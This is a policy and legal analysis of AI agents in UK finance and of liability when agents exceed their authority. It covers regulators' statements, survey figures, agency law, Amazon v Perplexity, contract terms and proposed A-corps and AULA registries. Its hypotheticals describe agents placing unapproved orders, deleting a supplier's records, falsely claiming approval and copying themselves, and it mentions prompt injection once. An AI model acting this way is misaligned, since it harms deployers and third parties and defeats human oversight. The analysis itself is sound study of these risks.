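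Personal agents rarely stay within one regulator's field. An agent that reads its user's emails, finds a cheaper insurer and pays the first premium could raise questions about data protection, consumer rights and financial services. In the UK, the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority, the data protection regulator and Ofcom, which regulates communications, coordinate work on these overlaps through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement published on 30 October, explains how existing laws apply to personal agents and what each regulator is doing about them. In November, the DRCF (2026) sent ministers a letter setting out what the regulators expect of companies that launch such agents.

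An earlier DRCF paper gives more detail. As Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, agents should produce auditable records and see only the data they need. Businesses should tell consumers when they use agents and set clear thresholds for passing a decision to a person. Where a decision has legal or similarly significant consequences, that person's involvement must be real. Anthropic's experiment with approval requests suggests that real human involvement will be the hardest of these to achieve.

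### How many financial firms use agents

The best figures on financial firms' use of agents come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (26 October 2026), a survey the Bank of England ran with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024. Only 105 firms answered the full survey, and 80% of those had deployed agents.

That is 84 firms. The share of all 196 that had agents could be anywhere from 43%, if none of the other 91 firms used them, to 89%, if all of them did. This range covers only the firms that took part. Legal 500 also warns against reading too much into the comparison with 2024, because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed.

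The firms may also have meant different things by "agent". UK Finance, the trade body for UK banks, complained in its *Response to call for views* (2025) that agentic AI had no consistent definition, which made its risks hard to classify. One bank might count an assistant that searches internal documents, while another counts only software that can act on what it finds.

What agents are allowed to do matters more for supervision than how many firms use them. Most agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, or about two firms if that is a share of the 105 firms. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

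These answers are firms' own descriptions of their agents. An agent with a decision-support role may also hold a credential that can move money, and the published figures wouldn't show this. Supervisors could learn more by asking a sample of firms to compare each agent's disclosed role with its actual permissions.

Firms' ability to take responsibility for agents is also likely to depend on suppliers. Other companies supplied 39% of the AI systems in the survey and 53% of those the firms considered most important. Many firms had not tested their plans for leaving a cloud provider. A senior manager who is formally accountable for an agent may still depend on a supplier to explain what it did or keep it running.

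### Whether the existing rules are enough

Sheldon Mills's *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), a review commissioned by the FCA's board, makes the fullest case for keeping the current rules. It concludes that the regulatory framework "remains sound". The framework sets outcomes for firms to achieve instead of prescribing technology, so it can apply to new kinds of business. Mills received 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing how the Senior Managers Regime assigns accountability.

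The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* likewise found that firms strongly supported the current approach over new AI-specific rules. This is useful evidence that firms can work with the framework, but weaker evidence that it protects customers, since companies seldom ask for stricter regulation. Mills was also assessing his own employer's framework and, by his account, had helped to build the Consumer Duty.

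Mills describes five stages through which people move from using AI as a tool to watching it act within agreed limits. The stages have the same names as Feng and colleagues' levels, from operator to observer, but they don't always match. At Mills's "consultant" stage, the AI recommends and the human decides, whereas at Feng and colleagues' "consultant" level, the agent leads and consults the user. A bank that reports a "consultant" agent to a supervisor should therefore say which scale it is using.

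Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as agents move along the spectrum, especially where models change and firms depend on outside suppliers. He agrees that the Senior Managers Regime still applies but says firms and regulators must work out how. The law firm Freshfields (2026) summarises the Review as saying that both the Regime and the Consumer Duty will face more pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them.

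Much of the uncertainty is about what counts as "reasonable steps". A manager can read every transfer the savings agent proposes if there are ten a day. If there are 100,000, the manager has to rely on limits, samples and alerts, and the FCA hasn't prescribed how much of each is enough. Flexible standards help because a rule written for the agents of 2026 could soon be out of date. But a short list of minimum requirements would still apply after most changes in technology. Regulators could require every agent that can move customers' money to have a named owner, a limit enforced outside the model and a tested way to stop it. Most careful banks would have these anyway, and supervisors could easily check the others.

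The consumer group Which? said in its submission to Mills that new AI products could harm consumers quickly, and asked the FCA to consider whether it had the powers to intervene promptly. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs on 13 October that he wasn't asking for new powers yet because he wanted to make full use of existing ones first. He accepted that the boundary of regulation might eventually have to move. AI tools that give general information instead of a personal recommendation are currently outside it.

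This gap affects many people. In Mills's consumer research, about 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial advice. The FCA found that only 40% of consumers realised they would have no recourse after acting on such advice. It has asked AI providers for clear disclaimers. These are useful and easy to add, but people who leave an agent to manage their money may never see them. Changing the boundary would be more effective but much slower, because Parliament would have to do it. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to review the existing boundary within three to six months of the Review's publication in July.

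Some risks arise across firms rather than within any one of them. Thousands of customers' agents could move savings to the same bank on the afternoon it raises its interest rate. Each agent would be acting within its authority, and every senior manager involved might have taken reasonable steps, but the banks losing deposits could still be in difficulty. Mills considers such system-wide effects the most significant change for the FCA to monitor. He recommends that the regulator use AI itself to find patterns that no single firm can see.

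National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA is building an agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, where the FCA receives a billion rows of data a day. The agent should free staff for harder cases. It also makes the FCA a deployer of agents. A firm that the agent flags will want to know whether a person checked the finding, what else the agent is allowed to do, and whom to call if the finding is wrong.

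## Who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority

When a bank's agent breaks a limit, the regulator knows which senior manager to question. A supplier that takes an order from an agent mainly wants to know whether it will be paid. Suppose the purchasing agent orders £8,000 of cutting tools from an approved supplier without the purchasing manager's approval, and Example Components doesn't want them. Whether the company has to pay depends on contract law and the law of agency, which governs when one person can make commitments for another.

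### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

English and US courts recognise three main ways a human agent, such as a company's buyer, can bind a principal, though the courts differ on some details.

- **Actual authority** comes from what the principal tells the agent. A buyer who may spend £5,000 can also do whatever the job ordinarily requires, such as agreeing a delivery date.
- **Apparent authority** comes from what the principal leads an outsider to believe. If a company lets someone deal with suppliers as its buyer, a supplier can reasonably assume that the buyer may place orders of a normal size, even if the company has privately forbidden it. Buyers can't usually create this authority just by claiming to have it.
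- **Ratification** happens afterwards. If the company learns what the buyer did and keeps the goods anyway, the law treats the buyer as having had authority all along.

If none of these applies, the company owes nothing under the contract, but the supplier can usually claim compensation from the buyer who wrongly claimed to have authority. The supplier cannot do this when the buyer is an AI agent, because the agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it.

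In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and owes them loyalty, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law from 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In August 2026 a US appeals court likewise called a shopping assistant "a tool, not a person" when interpreting a law on computer access. The court found little or no case law on who is responsible for what AI agents do. The rules on human agents therefore apply only by analogy.

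A court could also skip the analogy and treat the agent's order as the company's own. It would consider how a reasonable supplier would have understood the order, so a limit the supplier couldn't have known about would make no difference. Singapore's Court of Appeal took a similar approach to trading software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). The software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the court held that the trading platform was wrong to cancel the sales. To decide whether the seller had taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That software followed fixed rules, but someone who writes a prompt for a language model has much less idea what it will do, so a court would have to adapt the test.

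### Three versions of the £8,000 order

The two approaches probably lead to the same results for the purchasing agent. No court appears to have decided a case like this one, so the results below are predictions based on older cases.

| The £5,000 limit | What the supplier could reasonably believe | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The agent may place an ordinary order for a workshop | The company has to pay |
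| Published | The agent needs approval for this order | The company doesn't have to pay, unless it keeps the tools |
| Published, but the company routinely honoured larger orders | The company no longer applies the limit | The company probably has to pay |

An agent that exceeds a private limit has no actual authority to place the order, but the company gave it an email address and an order form and paid for its earlier purchases. An £8,000 order for cutting tools is not unusual for a workshop. If the agent had ordered £80,000 of watches, the supplier should have checked with the company.

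A published limit helps the company only if the supplier knew about it or should have known. The company's position is strong if the limit was in its supply agreement or in the signed token that came with the order, but weaker if the limit was on a web page that the supplier had no reason to read.

The exception for approved purchases creates another problem, because the agent might wrongly tell the supplier that the manager has approved the order. In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), a customer knew that a bank manager couldn't approve a loan himself, but the manager falsely said that head office had approved it. The English Court of Appeal still held the bank to the offer, because a manager in his position could be expected to pass on such decisions. A supplier could make the same argument about the purchasing agent. The company should therefore publish how suppliers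 can confirm an approval, for example by checking the purchasing manager's own signature.

In the third version, suppose Example Components paid for six unapproved orders of between £6,000 and £9,000 last year. The supplier could rely on *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), in which a board let one director act as managing director without ever appointing him, and that company had to pay the architects he hired. Example Components could reply that its limit always allowed larger purchases with approval, and that the supplier had assumed the manager approved those six. This is a good reply if the supplier had no way to tell that the orders were unapproved, but much less convincing if the agent confirmed each one within seconds at three in the morning. Example Components could have avoided the argument by writing to the supplier after the first such order to say that it was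 accepting that purchase only.

### Whether declaring a limit protects the deployer

Declaring a limit can therefore protect a deployer from a supplier who knew about it, provided the deployer sticks to it. It gives less protection when the agent contradicts the published information. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Another page on the airline's website correctly said that he couldn't. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it harder for a deployer to rely on a published limit that its agent contradicts.

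Publishing a limit without enforcing it could count against the deployer. Suppose a supplier lets the deployer's purchasing agent log in to its stock system because the agent's published entry allows it only to request quotes, place orders and pay. No software enforces this limit, and the agent deletes stock records that the supplier spends £40,000 restoring. The deployer will struggle to argue that it never considered the risk, because publishing the limit showed it knew the agent shouldn't do anything else.

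US courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

If restricting the agent would have cost £200 and the chance of this accident was 2% a year, the expected annual loss was 0.02 × £40,000 = £800, so the company should have restricted it. English courts weigh similar factors without a formula. The company could still argue that the supplier should itself have limited the login, which might reduce the compensation.

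*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that deployers can't use an agent's unpredictability as an excuse. The law requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen, and there are now published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions. The paper concludes that a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority.

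This argument is persuasive about what a careful company should do, but a claimant also has to show that the company owed them a duty of care. English law generally doesn't require companies to protect strangers from purely financial loss. A company can take on that duty by making a statement it expects someone to rely on, so publishing a limit on an agent's authority might help create the duty that the company then breaches. No court appears to have decided whether it does.

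Two US lawsuits filed in November 2026 may clarify what happens when a company's statements about its controls are wrong. According to Blycha and colleagues, California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and made misleading public statements about safety. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed class action over Perplexity's browser, Comet. The plaintiffs say Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of every page they visited after they had turned off access to their browsing history. As of the end of November, Perplexity hadn't filed a response and the court hadn't ruled on the claims.

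If a company published nothing for fear of misleading someone, it would probably have to pay for the £8,000 order, and in a lawsuit it might have to hand over its internal register anyway. It could instead reduce that risk by publishing the limits and marking which ones its software enforces.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The purchasing agent also needs permission from the businesses whose systems it uses. A user may authorise an agent to shop on a website whose owner doesn't allow agents. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025.

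Perplexity's Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents weren't welcome. Perplexity didn't have the Assistant identify itself; if it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant.

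Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures was a helpful precedent. As Mondaq summarises it, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a platform could revoke a company's access even though users had willingly shared their logins. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily banned the Assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) interprets the decision to mean that an agent might break the law if it ignores a site's refusal, even if the user has given it permission. The Ninth Circuit put the ban on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

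On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the Assistant isn't a person. The court therefore had to decide whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. It held that the user had done so, because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the court didn't count this as access. In the Power Ventures case, the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook.

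The court also interpreted the law narrowly because it carries criminal penalties. Amazon's reading could have made ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak too. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price.

The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether a user's permission outweighs a site's refusal. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reads the ruling as suggesting that developers aren't automatically responsible for what their agents do. This reading is fair, but Smith limited the decision to the facts before the court. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort, and whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site. He also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

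If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may be breaking its terms. Example Components could therefore be in breach of contract if its purchasing agent ordered from a supplier whose terms ban agents, even if the agent stayed within the limits the company had set. Amazon made a similar argument about Meta's agent, Muse, in September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a popup warned Muse's users that the agent was violating conditions they had agreed to.

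Amazon says that shopping agents should respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity says that people have a right to use whatever AI they choose, and that Amazon objects to agents because they don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon has the better argument about who controls its website, since customers can't authorise access to a site they don't control. But Amazon sells its own agents, so a ban on everyone else's could also protect it from competition.

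No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the Assistant on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the lawsuit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

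### How contracts divide responsibility

If Example Components has to pay for the cutting tools, it may be able to recover some of the money from the agent's provider. Mayer Brown suggests dividing the work according to the companies' roles under AI laws. The provider would test the system and make sure it is accurate, while the deployer would decide how to use it and manage its prompts. The contract should also include a way to change these duties when the law changes.

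Mayer Brown advises companies to confirm that an action outside the agent's agreed limits counts as a breach of the contract. Without such a term, a provider could say that it promised only to supply the software and that mistakes are a normal risk of using it. Even with the term, the outcome should depend on what went wrong:

- If the provider promised a £5,000 cap and the cap failed, the provider should pay.
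- If the provider supplied a working cap and the company never switched it on, the company should bear the loss.
- If a supplier's document misled the model through prompt injection, the answer depends on which security measures each side had agreed to provide.

A cap on the provider's liability can leave the company with most of the loss even when the provider is at fault. Suppose the company resells the £8,000 of tools for £5,000 and loses £3,000. If the contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees of £1,200, the company still loses £1,800. A small company that can't negotiate a higher cap might be better off buying insurance or narrowing what the agent can do.

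These terms apply only between the company and its provider, so they don't reduce what the company owes the supplier and may not protect the provider from claims by outsiders. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The court didn't decide whether Workday was liable. Because the alleged agent was Workday itself, which is a legal person, the court didn't have to treat the software as one.

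### Registered companies run by AI

Contracts are little help if nobody can tell whose agent caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an agent improve their home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and works with agents from other companies. Months later, the FBI finds that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

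Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Every action would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, and an action without one would not legally count as the A-corp's. The owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could grant narrower permissions to others. The proposed registry and detailed public permissions would let a supplier check, before accepting an £8,000 order, whether the agent may spend that much.

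The certificate would connect each action to human owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the agents directly. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the agents running an A-corp would have reason to avoid fines and to share control only with agents they trust. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear.

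This last part is speculative. An agent set up for a week-long fraud has little reason to protect its A-corp's future. Markets may take years to remove badly run A-corps, while other people bear the losses. An A-corp could also have too little money to pay its victims. If Example Components moved its purchasing into an A-corp with £500 in the bank, the supplier would be worse off than if it had dealt with the company directly. A law could require A-corps to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital, but that would make them more expensive to set up.

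The proposal would also need new legislation. Delaware, where many US companies are registered, requires directors to be human, and Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough. An A-corp seems unnecessary for the purchasing agent because Example Components is already a legal person that the supplier can sue. The idea is more useful for agents that work for long periods across several companies and have no obvious person in charge.

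### Credentials tied to legal documents

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would leave agents without legal personality. An independent registry would list each agent as a legal object belonging to one or more identified people or companies. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the authority was entitled to do so.

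AULA would fill this gap by cryptographically linking the agent to a "smart legal instrument", a legal document with terms that software can check whenever the agent acts. For the purchasing agent, the document could name Example Components as the responsible company, show that the finance director was entitled to set the £5,000 limit, and require the manager's approval for orders above it. The software would refuse the £8,000 order under these terms. The document could also include a "legal context clause", so that the check takes account of the laws in force at that moment.

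This is closer to what a supplier needs than a delegation token alone, because the permission and the legal responsibility are in the same place. A company could also revoke the agent's authority through the system. But someone would have to turn laws and court decisions, including duties to act "reasonably", into terms that software can apply. A court could later disagree with that interpretation and hold the company liable even if it had followed all of AULA's checks.

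Blycha and colleagues acknowledge limits including how difficult the documents are to draft, liability that remains under ordinary law, and people and agents outside the system. They want organisations to admit only registered agents. This would make the registry more useful, but it would also let whoever runs it shut a business's agents out of the market, and small firms might struggle to pay for registration. Blycha and colleagues warn of "broad economic instability" if governments don't adopt such controls quickly enough, but list testing the system in practice among their open questions. A trial with a few companies and their suppliers would be a sensible first step because it could show whether the legal documents settle disputes that a signed £5,000 limit would not.
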